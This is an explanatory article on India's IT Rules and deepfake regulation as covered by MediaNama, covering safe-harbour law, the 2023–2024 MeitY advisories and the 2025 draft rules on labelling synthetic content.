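# MediaNama's coverage of deepfakes and India's IT Rules on synthetic content

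## MediaNama and the Indian rules it reports on

MediaNama is an Indian online publication on technology policy and digital business. Nikhil Pahwa, a journalist who had edited an earlier site, ContentSutra, for two years, founded it in June 2008 and still edits it. Since 2023 it has covered the Indian government's attempts to control deepfakes, which are realistic audio, images or video, made or altered with AI, that show people doing or saying things they did not. The government has worked mainly through the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021*, known as the IT Rules, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) writes and amends. The IT Rules apply to the platforms that carry deepfakes and do not punish the people who make them. They set the conditions for safe harbour, which protects platforms from legal liability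 for what their users post.

### The publication and its editor

In July 2015, Nieman Lab's *Are you a Western news company looking to expand to India?* likened MediaNama to "one part TechCrunch, two parts Business Insider", with policy analysis added. Policy has since become its main focus. Pahwa's *About / Contact* calls it a publication that chronicles digital policy in India, and the CV Pahwa (2025) published lists AI, payments, telecom, speech and privacy among MediaNama's subjects. Its readers are largely professional. Publishing Next, a publishing conference, names industry decision makers, policy specialists, entrepreneurs and investors as readers, and JGU Library, a university library, holds a licence for five users.

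Alongside its news reports, MediaNama briefs subscribers and runs discussions. In the summer of 2023, it held briefing calls on influencers, the regulation of online messaging and India's new data protection act. It also prepared a reading list for a discussion in Delhi on app bans and network fees, and confirmed more than 140 attendees. A week after that event, it formally relaunched advertising on its site. MediaNama also put out special newsletters that summer, including "AINext" on artificial intelligence.

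The events also produce articles. After a conference on digital markets in May 2023, MediaNama ran several reports on safe harbour under the heading *MarketsNama 2023*. Panellists wanted to keep the protection to support innovation, and one report raised the question of whether generative AI should have it too. Those were the panellists' opinions, not an editorial line, but MediaNama chose to cover safe harbour at this length half a year before deepfakes became a political issue in India. It has kept to the theme. The agenda that MediaNama (2026) circulated for a discussion in Delhi that April opened with a session on "Victims of Censorship in India", then covered takedown deadlines and the risk that platforms remove too much.

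Pahwa, MediaNama's editor, is also a campaigner who takes part in the policy process that MediaNama covers. In 2015 he led Save the Internet, a campaign for net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all traffic alike. He says more than two million people participated. Its targets included Free Basics, a Facebook service that gave people free access to selected websites and apps. Facebook later shut the service down in India. In 2016 Pahwa co-founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, which he chaired until he left in 2018. He has testified three times before Parliament's committee on information technology and has taken part in consultations at MeitY. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes him as a technology journalist and digital rights activist.

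MediaNama held a discussion called "Deep Fakes and Democracy" on 17 January 2024, with support from Meta and Google, as Biometric Update reported in *Deepfakes are a threat to India's democracy but also video KYC*. Three days later, in *Deepfakes and elections*, Pahwa (2024) took up a point that one speaker, Gautham Koorma, had made there. Platforms re-encode uploaded videos, and after small changes to a file, its hash, a fingerprint computed from the contents, no longer matches that of the known fake. Detection will therefore miss some fakes, and Pahwa concluded that "holding safe harbor to ransom" was the wrong approach. He also objected that the penalties would fall on platforms and not on the people who spread disinformation. The funding doesn't affect whether Koorma's technical point is correct, but Meta and Google both depend on safe harbour and had an interest in the conclusion.

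### Section 79 and safe harbour

An intermediary is a business that stores or transmits data on behalf of other people. *Amendments to IT Rules 2021*, by PRS Legislative Research, counts telecom and internet providers, online marketplaces, search engines and social media sites as intermediaries. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) protects these businesses when a user's post breaks the law. If someone uploads a defamatory video, the victim can sue the uploader but not, in principle, the host.

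To keep this protection, the host must not initiate the transmission, choose who receives it or modify the content, as Rahul P., a research fellow at the National Law School in Bengaluru, summarises the conditions. It must also observe due diligence. The IT Rules set out what due diligence requires, which is why *Safe Harbour and Content Moderation Regulation in India* (2023) describes the immunity as conditional. Under Rule 7, an intermediary that fails to observe the rules loses the protection of Section 79(1) and becomes liable to punishment under any law in force, including the IT Act and the Indian Penal Code, which was India's main criminal code in 2023.

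MeitY's *Action Against Deepfakes* (2024), a written answer to Parliament, warned of platforms "automatically losing exemption from liability" if they neglected their duties. In *The Meta episode*, the legal news site Bar and Bench instead reads the Act as leaving a court to decide whether a platform has forfeited protection, in litigation over a particular piece of content.

Experience so far favours Bar and Bench. In July 2021 the government announced that Twitter had lost safe harbour because it had not appointed a grievance officer resident in India. Twitter contested this and eventually made the appointment, and according to ThePrint no court ever gave a final ruling. ThePrint's *No platform's ever lost safe harbour despite cases of delayed compliance* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee found in March 2026 that no platform had ever lost the protection, even after complying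 late with takedown notices. The threat of losing it has served more to pressure platforms than to penalise them.

Section 79(3) removes the protection from an intermediary that conspired in the unlawful act, aided it or induced it. An intermediary also loses the protection if it leaves material up after "receiving actual knowledge" of the unlawful use, or after a government notice. Parliament did not define actual knowledge, so it was unclear whether a platform has it once a stranger writes to complain that a video is unlawful.

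In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court read "actual knowledge" to mean knowledge of a court order for removal. The judges reasoned in paragraph 122, which the legal database CYRILLA reproduces, that companies such as Google and Facebook receive millions of requests and would otherwise have to decide for themselves which were legitimate. A government notice also counts, provided it keeps to the constitutional grounds for limiting speech. A request from a private party does not, according to WILMap, Stanford's database on intermediary liability. The same judgment struck down Section 66A, which made it an offence to send offensive messages online.

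Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules follows the judgment. In 2023 it gave platforms at most 36 hours to take material down after a court order or a notice from an authorised government agency. Rahul P. notes that the government cut this limit to three hours in February 2026. But the IT Rules also set deadlines for private complaints, and Rule 7 makes safe harbour depend on compliance with all of the rules. A platform that ignores a private complaint does not have "actual knowledge" as the Supreme Court defined it, but the government can still argue that the platform lost safe harbour by failing in due diligence. In 2023 it was still unsettled whether MeitY could validly make rules with that effect. *Safe Harbour and Content Moderation Regulation in India* records that various provisions had been challenged in High Courts across the country, and that the Supreme Court had told those courts to stop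 hearing the cases while it considered a request to take them all itself.

Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India (Mondaq, *Tech Ticker Issue 71 October 2025*, 2025) are classed as significant social media intermediaries and have further duties. Each must appoint a chief compliance officer who lives in India and can be held personally liable if the platform neglects due diligence. It also needs a resident grievance officer and a contact person whom the police can reach at any hour, and it must publish a monthly report on the complaints it has received.

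### Rule 3(1)(b) before 2025

Rule 3(1)(b) lists the content that a platform must make "reasonable efforts" to keep off its service. The text that MeitY consolidated on 6 April 2023 has eleven categories, numbered (i) to (xi), and the ministry gave Parliament the same figure in February 2024, though some published accounts count twelve. The categories cover material the user has no right to share, obscenity, harm to children, infringement of copyright and other intellectual property, misinformation, impersonation, threats to national security, malware, unverified online games, advertisements for such games, and anything that violates a law in force.

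Only nine of the eleven had any effect in 2023. Under Rule 4B, the gaming duties would begin three months after MeitY designated at least three self-regulatory bodies for online games, unless the government chose an earlier date. MeitY had not designated three bodies, and the government had not chosen an earlier date.

The duty had grown since 2021. The original rule had ten clauses, and a platform complied by telling users in its terms of service not to post such content. In October 2022 MeitY rewrote the rule to require platforms to make reasonable efforts to cause users not to post it. The new version, which had nine clauses, dropped the words "defamatory" and "libellous", added content that promotes enmity between religious or caste groups with intent to incite violence, and included the word "misinformation" in the clause on false information. In April 2023 the ministry added the two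 clauses on gaming and, with the words "by itself", extended the duty to the platform's own conduct.

Even so, Rule 3(1)(b) only requires platforms to make reasonable efforts, so a platform that made them and still missed a fake video has not broken this rule as written. MeitY went further than the wording when it told Parliament that the rule "prohibits eleven types of content on the Indian Internet".

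The IT Rules did not contain the word "deepfake" in 2023, so a fake had to fit one of the general clauses to be covered. Clause (vi) covers information that "impersonates another person" and does not mention intent. Clause (v) covers misinformation, but only where someone communicates it "knowingly and intentionally", so it fits poorly when a user forwards a fake believing it is real. MeitY nevertheless described deepfakes in its answer to Parliament as misinformation powered by AI, made "to dishonestly or fraudulently deceive" whoever receives it, which would exclude an obvious parody.

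The April 2023 amendment also added to clause (v) any information about the central government's business that an official fact-check unit identified as false. This addition made no difference to fakes of private individuals. The Bombay High Court struck it down in 2024, after a third judge broke a tie between the first two. A commentator on Verfassungsblog (2024) agrees with the outcome but thinks the ruling was too narrow, because it left the government able to force takedowns by threatening platforms with liability.

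### A fake video of an actress in 2023

In November 2023, a deepfake video that put the actor Rashmika Mandanna's face on another woman's body spread across social media in India, and MeitY sent platforms an advisory reminding them of their duties. How quickly a large social network must act on such a video depends on who contacts it and on what grounds.

| Who approaches the platform | Ground | Rule | Time allowed |
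|---|---|---|---|
| The actress, or someone on her behalf | Impersonation, including morphed images; nudity; a sexual act | 3(2)(b) | 24 hours |
| Any other user | Impersonation or misinformation | 3(2)(a) | 72 hours |
| A film studio whose footage the faker used | Copyright | 3(2)(a) | 15 days |
| A court or an authorised government agency | Unlawful content | 3(1)(d) | 36 hours |

Accounts that give a 24-hour deadline and accounts that give a 36-hour deadline are both correct, because they describe different duties. MeitY's answer to Parliament helped blur the distinction by placing complaints from impersonated people under Rule 3(1)(d), which covers official orders.

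The quickest way to get the video removed is for the actress or her agent to complain. If the video looks, on its face, like impersonation, the network must take "all reasonable and practicable measures" to remove it or disable access within 24 hours. She does not have to prove her case or go to court. If a fan reports the same clip without her authority, the network has 72 hours. After removal, the network must keep the video and its records for 180 days for investigators. The person who posted it may face prosecution under Section 66D of the IT Act for cheating by personation, which carries up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 100,000 rupees, as Outlook Business noted in *Centre Sends Out Advisory To Social Media Intermediaries Over Deepfakes*.

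The rules are weak on copies. Under Rule 4(4), significant social media intermediaries have a duty to try to detect exact duplicates of material they have already taken down, but only if they removed it under Rule 3(1)(d), after a court order or a government notice. If the actress got the video removed by complaining, that duty does not arise, and she may have to report each new upload herself. The exception is a video that simulates rape or child sexual abuse, which the same rule covers separately.

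If the network does nothing, she has 30 days to appeal to a Grievance Appellate Committee, a three-member panel appointed by the central government. The committee tries to decide within another 30 days, but a video can reach millions of people in an afternoon. She can also seek a court order. Once the network has the order and the 36 hours have passed, it has actual knowledge in the full sense of *Shreya Singhal*, and its safe harbour for that video is hard to defend. Before then, she would have to rely on Rule 7 and argue that missing the 24-hour deadline was enough for the network to lose safe harbour.

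Losing safe harbour would remove a defence, but a prosecutor or the actress's lawyers would still have to show that the network had itself broken some law. In its answer to Parliament, MeitY mentions Section 469 of the Penal Code, which covers forgery intended to harm a person's reputation, but it is not obvious that a company commits forgery by deleting a file too slowly. The chief compliance officer has more reason to worry, because under Rule 4(1)(a) that employee can be held personally liable after a hearing.

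A network that removes the video takes almost no legal risk by comparison. Under Rule 3(1)(d), removing listed content voluntarily or after a complaint does not count as interference that would forfeit safe harbour. A large platform that removes a post on its own initiative must notify the uploader first, explain why and offer a chance to dispute the decision. The IT Rules set deadlines in hours for taking down the actress's video, but they require only a decision "within a reasonable time" when a satirist wants a wrongly removed clip restored.

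## The deepfake advisories and platform meetings of 2023

The video of Rashmika Mandanna went viral on 6 November 2023. Social media users said the original clip showed a person of Indian origin living in Britain, according to LatestLY's *Govt asks social media firms to identify, remove misinformation, deepfakes*. Campaign India's *Government issues advisory to social media platforms after Rashmika Mandanna's deepfake video* (2023) printed stills of Mandanna and Zara Patel, the woman in the original clip, side by side. MeitY wrote to the largest platforms on 7 November. Over the next seven weeks, the government met the companies three times and promised new regulations, but sent a second letter instead.

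### From the first advisory to the second

An advisory is a letter in which MeitY sets out how it expects intermediaries to follow existing rules. The advisory of 7 November went only to significant social media intermediaries. It told them to make reasonable efforts to identify misinformation and deepfakes, to stop users from posting them and to remove them within 36 hours of a report, according to the official summary in FinTech BizNews' *Govt's advisory to social media intermediaries to remove deepfakes* (2023). MeitY reminded them that they could lose safe harbour if they failed. It also cited Section 66D of the IT Act, on cheating by personation, but that section applies to the person who cheats and so added nothing to the platforms' own duties. Outlook Business noted that the ministry had sent a similar letter in February.

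The rules set a 36-hour limit only for court orders and government notices, but Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister at MeitY, said the advisory's 36 hours ran from a report by "either a user or government authority". That gave platforms 12 hours more than the rules allow to act on a complaint from Mandanna, but only half the time allowed for a report from a fan. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, gives the advisory's limit as 24 hours from a victim's notice, which is the period in the rules. In *Protection Against Deepfake Video Crimes* (2023), a written answer to Parliament on 8 December, MeitY restated the 24-hour rule and did not mention 36 hours.

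On 17 November Prime Minister Narendra Modi warned the country about deepfakes. He had seen a video that appeared to show him dancing the garba, a traditional Indian dance, and he reportedly asked OpenAI to flag such material. *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India* (Waghre, 2026) reports that the video was real footage of a man known as Modi's double. Even a perfect deepfake detector would not have flagged it. (Prateek Waghre used to run the Internet Freedom Foundation, which Pahwa co-founded.) During the election campaign of May 2024, someone made a synthetic video of Modi dancing, and Modi called it a "delight".

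The day after Modi's warning, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister in charge of MeitY, said that platforms had answered the advisory with an account of their measures but that the government wanted more, Storyboard18's *MeitY plans meeting with social media giants to address deepfake concerns* reported. He met academics, industry bodies and social media companies on 23 November. The ministry's statement, which appears in India Education Diary's *Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Engages Stakeholders on Deepfake Concerns* (2023), has four headings:

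- **Detection:** finding deepfakes both before and after users post them.
- **Prevention:** stopping deepfakes from spreading.
- **Reporting:** fast and effective complaint procedures.
- **Awareness:** educating the public.

The participants agreed to name practical steps under each heading within ten days. Vaishnaw also promised regulation, through either a new law or an amendment to the existing rules. The Tribune quoted him as saying that drafting would start "today itself", and MeitY would invite public comments.

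Chandrasekhar took a different line on 24 November. He said the current rules could deal with deepfakes, and he gave platforms seven days to bring their terms of use into line with them, as DT Next's *Centre gives 7-day deadline to social media platforms to address deepfakes* reported. He also wanted platforms to remind users of the rules, for example at every login. An unnamed source said he called this "non-negotiable", according to Dawn (2023), and he threatened to issue directions if the companies refused. The Morning Standard's *Deepfakes* (2023) added that the government would help citizens file police reports against platforms. MeitY then announced that every platform had agreed to align its content guidelines with the rules, which Rule 3(1)(b) already required.

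At a review meeting on 5 December, the government told platforms that all eleven kinds of prohibited content corresponded to offences in the Penal Code, according to Rediff's *Govt Warns Social Media on Deepfakes*. Three days later Vandana Chavan, a member of the upper house, asked whether existing laws were adequate, whether the government planned stricter ones and how long platforms took to remove objectionable content. MeitY's reply listed existing provisions and the advice it had already sent. It gave no removal times and did not mention the regulations that Vaishnaw had promised two weeks earlier to start drafting.

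### What the December advisory required

The advisory of 26 December went to all intermediaries. Chandrasekhar said in the official release, reprinted in CRN's *MeitY issues advisory to all intermediaries to comply with existing IT rules*, that it contained the procedures industry had "agreed to" at the meetings. The ministry did not share the full text at the time, according to JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023). But MeitY's *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024), an answer to Parliament on 9 February, listed nine directions. One repeated the warning about losing safe harbour. The table compares the other eight with the rules then in force.

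| What MeitY told platforms to do | What the IT Rules already required |
|---|---|
| Ensure that users do not post prohibited content | Reasonable efforts to stop them |
| Explain the prohibited content at registration and at every login | Terms of service, with a reminder at least once a year |
| Make users aware of criminal penalties | No specific duty |
| State in the terms of service that the platform must report legal violations to the police | Help for investigators who ask, within 72 hours |
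| Identify and remove misinformation and impersonation, including deepfakes | Reasonable efforts to keep them off; removal after a valid complaint or order |
| Offer simple reporting tools, including inside the app | A complaints procedure, with no set design |
| Obey the Grievance Appellate Committees on time and publish a report | The same |
| Take additional measures against advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps | Reasonable efforts against unlawful content in general |

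Most of the additions are easy to meet. A platform can provide login reminders with a pop-up, which users will soon learn to dismiss. The demand that platforms identify deepfakes matters far more, because it means finding fakes that nobody has reported. In November MeitY had asked only for "reasonable efforts" to do this. Its list of the December directions omits this qualification, and in the same answer it described its policy as "zero tolerance", aimed at "100% compliance".

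### Whether an advisory binds anyone

Sinha, a fellow at the website Tech Policy Press, argues that advisories have no statutory force and can only explain existing law. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and the law firm JSA also say that advisories are not binding rules, and JSA adds in *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) that Indian courts have held this many times. On this view, a platform risks its safe harbour by ignoring Rule 3(1)(b), but not by merely leaving out the login reminder.

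On 16 January 2024, Chandrasekhar came close to conceding that the advisory was not binding. He complained that compliance had been "mixed" and said of the changes he wanted in platforms' terms of use, "That prescription is not there in the rules". So he promised to write the advisory into the IT Rules within a week, according to ThePrint's *Deepfake issue*. This would have been unnecessary if the advisory were already binding.

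Three weeks later, MeitY gave the lower house its warning about "automatically" losing safe harbour. The warning is hard to parse because it mentions the advisory but seems to describe a failure to observe the due diligence prescribed in the IT Rules. A lawyer could read it as a restatement of Rule 7, but a company with staff in India might still prefer to add the pop-up.

An advisory could also matter indirectly in court, as evidence that a platform had done too little. Waghre complained in the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* that the government had never explained what counts as "reasonable efforts", although people had raised the question in consultations. MeitY's advisories come closest to an explanation, so the ministry could cite them. In 2026 it proposed to make such advisories binding.

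The ministry did not issue the amended rules within a week, or within the year. When Parliament asked about deepfakes again in November 2024, MeitY (2024) listed the amendments of October 2022 and April 2023 but none later. The ministry published its first draft on synthetic content in October 2025, almost two years after Vaishnaw said drafting would start "today itself".

### MediaNama's discussion in January 2024

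Pahwa set out his position in the Times of India on 3 January. According to his summary in *The real problem with AI fakery* (Pahwa, 2024), the article calls the government's efforts "commendable" but opposes making platforms liable for deepfakes. He argued that detection can never be fully accurate, and that no platform could survive liability for everything it missed. He also argued that platforms cannot easily tell whether a fake is malicious, satirical or part of a fact-check. He feared that pressure to police WhatsApp and Signal would become pressure to remove their encryption. He wanted the government to hold a public consultation and require platforms to remove deepfakes on a "best efforts" basis.

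Chandrasekhar rejected that standard on 16 January. He said prohibited content was not a matter of the platforms' "best effort" and that the government was ready to block any platform that took a "casual attitude" to deepfakes.

MediaNama held its online discussion, "Deep Fakes and Democracy", the next day, with support from Meta and Google. The speakers included Rakesh Maheshwari, a former senior official at MeitY, as well as researchers and fact-checkers.

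One speaker, Gautham Koorma, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that re-encoding hampers hash matching. An ordinary cryptographic hash depends on every bit of a file, and platforms change those bits when they compress videos or alter their resolution for different devices. If someone downloads a fake from one network and posts it on another, the copy's hash won't match the original's. Cropping the picture or adding a caption has the same effect.

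Perceptual hashes partly solve this problem. They summarise how a picture looks, so they survive compression better than exact hashes, but larger edits can still defeat them. A platform can loosen the match to catch those edits, but then it will also catch more innocent videos. Neither kind of hash helps with a new fake, because it isn't in the database yet.

A platform can catch new fakes only with software that looks for traces of AI generation, and compression can destroy those traces too. MediaNama's report on the event, which Biometric Update summarised, says that audio detectors that are 90 per cent accurate in the laboratory do worse on clips from social media. Even 90 per cent is poor for this purpose, because a detector that made mistakes equally often on real and fake clips would wrongly flag about 100,000 of every million real ones.

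In Biometric Update's *India threatens to block platforms for spreading deepfakes ahead of elections*, Jency Jacob, the editor of the fact-checking site BoomLive, described two problems that better software would not solve: people cut the label off a satirical clip and forward it as real, and some political accounts call themselves satire as a "smokescreen".

Another speaker, Shivam Shankar Singh, asked what happens to the politicians who spread fakes. He said the Election Commission had brought few cases against them for disinformation, and those had been withdrawn, often depending on who won the election. Parties also flood the commission with more complaints than it can handle. Pahwa concluded that the authorities found it easier to pass the problem to platforms. He complained that only platforms would face penalties, which was wrong about the law, since Section 66D already covered people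 who use a fake to cheat, but has proved more accurate about enforcement. On the eve of voting in Maharashtra in November 2024, the official account of the ruling party, the BJP, posted what it called leaked recordings implicating a member of a rival party. Fact-checkers' analyses indicated that AI had generated at least three of the clips. Waghre found no public evidence that the commission had acted, and the posts were still online in January 2026. However, the "Deep Fakes Elections" that Pahwa had warned of did not happen. Two fact-checking organisations reported that synthetic media made up no significant share of the false claims they debunked during the 2024 general election.

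Pahwa was largely right that safe harbour should not depend on detection, and the ministry was largely right that the existing rules already covered deepfakes, though the two views seem to contradict each other. When Mandanna complains about a video, she tells the platform where it is, so a moderator only has to look at it and take it down within 24 hours. MeitY did not need a new rule to require that, and nothing Koorma said excuses a platform that misses the deadline.

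Platforms must find copies and unreported fakes themselves. For this, the rules require "reasonable efforts", which is close to the "best efforts" that Pahwa wanted. His objection applies to the ministry's additional demand, made in December and January, that platforms ensure no user posted a deepfake, which no detector could guarantee. But Pahwa overstated the danger when he wrote that no platform could survive the liability. ThePrint reported in 2026 that no platform had ever lost safe harbour.

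According to Biometric Update's summary, the recommendations in MediaNama's report on the event include having platforms remove deepfakes or quietly limit their reach, making AI-generated content detectable, and possibly banning deepfakes by political parties during the election. Several of these measures would cost Meta and Google money. The report also suggests mandatory digital fingerprinting, although it warns that bad actors can remove watermarks.

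### The AI advisories of March 2024

In February 2024 a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Modi was a fascist. It replied that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". Chandrasekhar said on X that the answer violated the IT Rules and the criminal code.

On 1 March MeitY sent all intermediaries and platforms a new advisory, which it described as a continuation of the December one. MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024) told them to obtain the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users. They also had to label such models as fallible and ensure their systems did not permit bias or threaten elections. Those whose tools could produce deepfakes had to attach a label or permanent metadata that could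 identify the output as synthetic or trace it to its creator. MeitY wanted a compliance report within 15 days.

The ministry did not define "unreliable", and every large language model makes mistakes, so the advisory, read literally, required permission for any chatbot. Startups protested that only giant companies could afford the process. On 4 March Chandrasekhar said the advisory applied to "significant platforms" and not to startups, and he described permission as a kind of insurance against liability for harm. Sinha objected that no legal provision seemed to let the government offer such protection, and asked why, if it existed, startups should not have it too. According to JSA, both ministers also said the advisory was not binding.

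MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March, "presumably due to industry concerns", according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024). The new version dropped the requirements for government permission and a compliance report. The IAPP noted that platforms still had to warn users that untested models might be unreliable. MeitY returned to the idea of permanent metadata in an October 2025 draft amendment to the IT Rules.

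## The 2025 draft on labelling synthetically generated information

MeitY published the draft on 22 October 2025 and asked for comments by 6 November, a deadline it later extended to 13 November, Storyboard18 reported. Before the draft, the ministry had asked for labels on synthetic content only in advisories. The draft would have made labelling part of due diligence, so a company that neglected it could lose safe harbour.

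Tattle (2025), an Indian civic technology group, quotes a background note in which MeitY warned that people could use deepfakes to "spread misinformation, damage reputations, manipulate or influence elections, or commit financial fraud". The ministry wanted "a clear legal basis" for labelling, traceability and accountability, according to ThePrint. Rajeev Chandrasekhar had conceded in January 2024 that the rules lacked some of what he was asking for. MeitY also said it wanted to make users more aware of synthetic content while leaving room for AI innovation, Firstpost reported.

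### The clauses

MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025) defines synthetically generated information as information that is "artificially or algorithmically created, generated, modified or altered using a computer resource" and "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". The definition does not mention AI, deception or harm, and it covers text as well as pictures and sound.

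Under Rule 2(1A), references in the IT Rules to information used to commit an unlawful act would have included synthetic information. This would have applied to the list of prohibited content, takedown orders, the tracing of a message's first sender and the detection duties of large platforms. Banerjee's (2025) *Comments on the Draft amendments to Information Technology*, submitted for the consumer policy group CUTS International, supported the clause because it removed doubt without making anything newly illegal. WITNESS (2025), an international organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, wanted MeitY to delete it as needless and risky. The clause would have changed little by itself, because MeitY had held since 2023 that the existing rules covered deepfakes.

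Under Rule 3(3), intermediaries that offer tools for making or altering synthetic content would have to give every item a prominent label or a "permanent unique metadata or identifier", and could not enable anyone to change, suppress or remove the label or identifier. Provenance metadata is normally hidden inside a file, but the draft required it to be visible or audible, so in practice every item needed a label that people could see or hear. The label had to cover at least 10 per cent of the display in a picture or video, or come in the first 10 per cent of the running time in audio.

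Rule 4(1A) dealt with significant social media intermediaries. Before a post went up, the platform would have to do three things:

- ask the user to declare whether the content was synthetic;
- check the answer with "reasonable and appropriate technical measures", such as automated tools;
- display a clear label if the declaration or the check showed that the content was synthetic.

The 10 per cent minimum did not apply to this label. A platform that "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" synthetic content that broke the rules would count as having failed to exercise due diligence.

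Banerjee understood Rule 4(1A) to cover only public posts, but the rule has no exception for private messages and applies to "uploading" as well as publishing. Sending a video over WhatsApp is arguably uploading it. WhatsApp cannot see the encrypted messages its users send, so it could check the file only on the user's phone. WITNESS asked for strong safeguards for encrypted communications.

Under the draft, a platform would also not lose safe harbour for removing prohibited content, synthetic or not, through its own reasonable efforts or after a complaint. Rule 3(1)(d) already gave nearly the same protection. The new wording did not protect a platform that removed a harmless AI-generated landscape only because it had no label, since such an image is not prohibited content.

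WITNESS feared that platforms would use the protection to delete any post made with AI assistance. It proposed limiting the protection to removals made in good faith after verified complaints, with notice to the user and, where feasible, a way to appeal. Large platforms already had to notify users when they removed posts on their own initiative, so the proposal would have mattered most on smaller platforms. Banerjee criticised the phrase "good faith" as too vague, but the phrase does not appear in the draft.

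### The 10 per cent label

In an image 1920 pixels wide and 1080 high, the label must cover at least 207,360 of the 2,073,600 pixels, equivalent to a strip across the full width, 108 pixels high. In a vertical phone video at the same resolution, the strip is 192 pixels high. For audio, 10 per cent is the first 18 seconds of a three-minute song or the first 12 minutes of a two-hour podcast.

MeitY did not make clear whether an audio label must fill the first 10% of a recording or only occur within it. Banerjee read the requirement the stricter way and objected that a ten-minute recording would need a minute of disclosure. On the looser reading, a podcaster could put a five-second notice in the twelfth minute of a two-hour episode, and anyone who stopped listening before then would miss it.

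A fixed minimum does stop a company from hiding a tiny label in a corner, and an inspector can measure it. WITNESS preferred an icon or other marking in proportion to the content. That would suit more kinds of media, but it would leave companies and the ministry to argue about what counts as prominent.

Even a large label is easy to remove. Cropping the 1080-pixel image to 972 pixels cuts off the strip. Rule 3(3) stops the service that made the image from offering a way to remove the label, but it does not apply to the maker of a separate editing program. A critic in Rediff's *AI Rules Put Social Media Under Scanner* (2025) said a person with no technical skill could remove a label "within minutes".

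WITNESS wanted the visible marking to point to tamper-evident metadata built on C2PA, an open standard for recording how a file was made, which WITNESS itself has helped shape. Metadata can carry far more detail than a visible marking, but Tattle noted that companies were adopting the standard slowly. WITNESS also saw a privacy risk in the draft's "unique" identifier, which might let someone track a file and its creator. It wanted the metadata to record the tools and process, and to name the user only with consent.

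MediaNama took up the draft at once. Its reporter Pandey (2025), in *Top Five Concerns with MeitY’s Draft Synthetic Information Rules*, published on 23 October, described the amendment as an attempt to obtain "a clear legal basis" for regulating synthetic information. On 28 October MediaNama published a guide to the draft by Rajeev (2025), in *Policy Brief*. In between, on 27 October, came a second article by Pandey (2025), in *Will India’s Proposed Synthetic Information Rules Require Watermarks on VR Experiences?*

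The wording of the draft suggests that realistic virtual reality would need a label. Nishith Desai Associates' *Proposed rules for AI generated content amid deepfake concerns* also suggests that the definition could include VR scenes made to resemble reality. It is much less clear how a label would cover 10 per cent of the display in a headset. A label fixed in front of the wearer's eyes would block a tenth of the view for the whole session, while one fixed to a wall in the virtual room would disappear whenever the wearer turned around. The draft does not specify which is required. Someone inside a virtual room has usually put on a headset to get there, and so is unlikely to mistake it for a real one.

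Sharma (2025) reported in *Draft deepfake rules not practical* that the Internet and Mobile Association of India, an industry body, called the proposals "unimplementable". MeitY later dropped the 10 per cent minimum, according to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content*.

### Harmless edits and satire

Critics argued that the definition was too broad. Tattle said it would cover photo filters, brightness changes, remixes of existing music and text corrected by an AI spell-checker. Banerjee used an AI tool to adjust the colour and sharpness of a news photograph, and pointed out that the result would need a label covering a tenth of its surface. IGAP, an Indian policy think tank, objected that the draft had no "materiality threshold", meaning a test of whether an edit changes anything important. It said the EU, China and South Korea have narrower definitions and exempt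 parody, satire and art, according to Storyboard18's *IGAP flags overreach in MeitY’s draft deepfake regulations, warns of pre-emptive censorship*.

MeitY's best answer is that content must also appear "authentic or true" to need a label, so a crude cartoon of a minister is exempt. A realistic parody would need one, but the label does the satirist little harm and may help, because people forward satirical clips as real.

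This answer does not work for the news photograph, and the critics were right about that case. A genuine picture with the brightness turned up appears authentic because it is, so it meets both parts of the definition. A large label calling it synthetic would mislead readers.

Banerjee and Tattle disagreed about how to fix the definition. Banerjee wanted it to cover content "intended to appear authentic or true". But Rule 3(3) requires a label when a tool produces an image, and the tool cannot detect how the user intends to use it. Tattle wanted to limit labels to content that is entirely AI-generated, which is easier to apply but leaves out face swaps such as the Rashmika Mandanna video.

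WITNESS proposed the most usable definition. It would cover substantial changes that materially affect the form or meaning of the content and are intended, or reasonably likely, to mislead people about its origin. It would exempt translation, captioning, restoration and similar help unless they altered the meaning. A moderator can often judge whether a picture is likely to mislead without knowing who made it or why, though that judgment will be harder to automate.

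### Detection as a legal duty

IT for Change (2025), an Indian group that works on technology and social justice, pointed out that users who want to deceive will not declare that their content is synthetic. Other users will forward a fake without knowing it is one. Rule 4(1A) therefore depends on the platform's own checks.

WITNESS, which runs a service that analyses suspected deepfakes, called automated verification "technically unreliable and unsuited to legal obligations". It had found that tools gave inconsistent results across files and types of media and could not distinguish harmless from harmful uses of AI. Tattle wrote that audio detectors did badly on real samples and that image and video detectors could recognise only altered faces. Such image and video detectors would miss an invented flood or an empty burning street.

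Even a much better detector would mislabel many real posts, because most posts are real. Suppose users upload a million files, 50,000 of them synthetic, and the detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of each kind. It flags 47,500 synthetic files but also 47,500 real ones, so half of its labels are wrong. Banerjee gave the example of a platform labelling a citizen journalist's genuine footage of police misconduct as AI-generated because the video quality is poor.

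Banerjee nevertheless supported Rule 4(1A). It required platforms to take reasonable measures, which they could do and still miss some fakes: "And that's fine if they try." Platforms had to consider the nature, format and source of the content, so they could scan a video from a new account more closely than one from an established news outlet. Banerjee also suggested starting with deepfake videos and addressing AI-written text later, because it is very hard to detect. A ministry official told Rediff that the big technology companies had assured the government they had the necessary tools.

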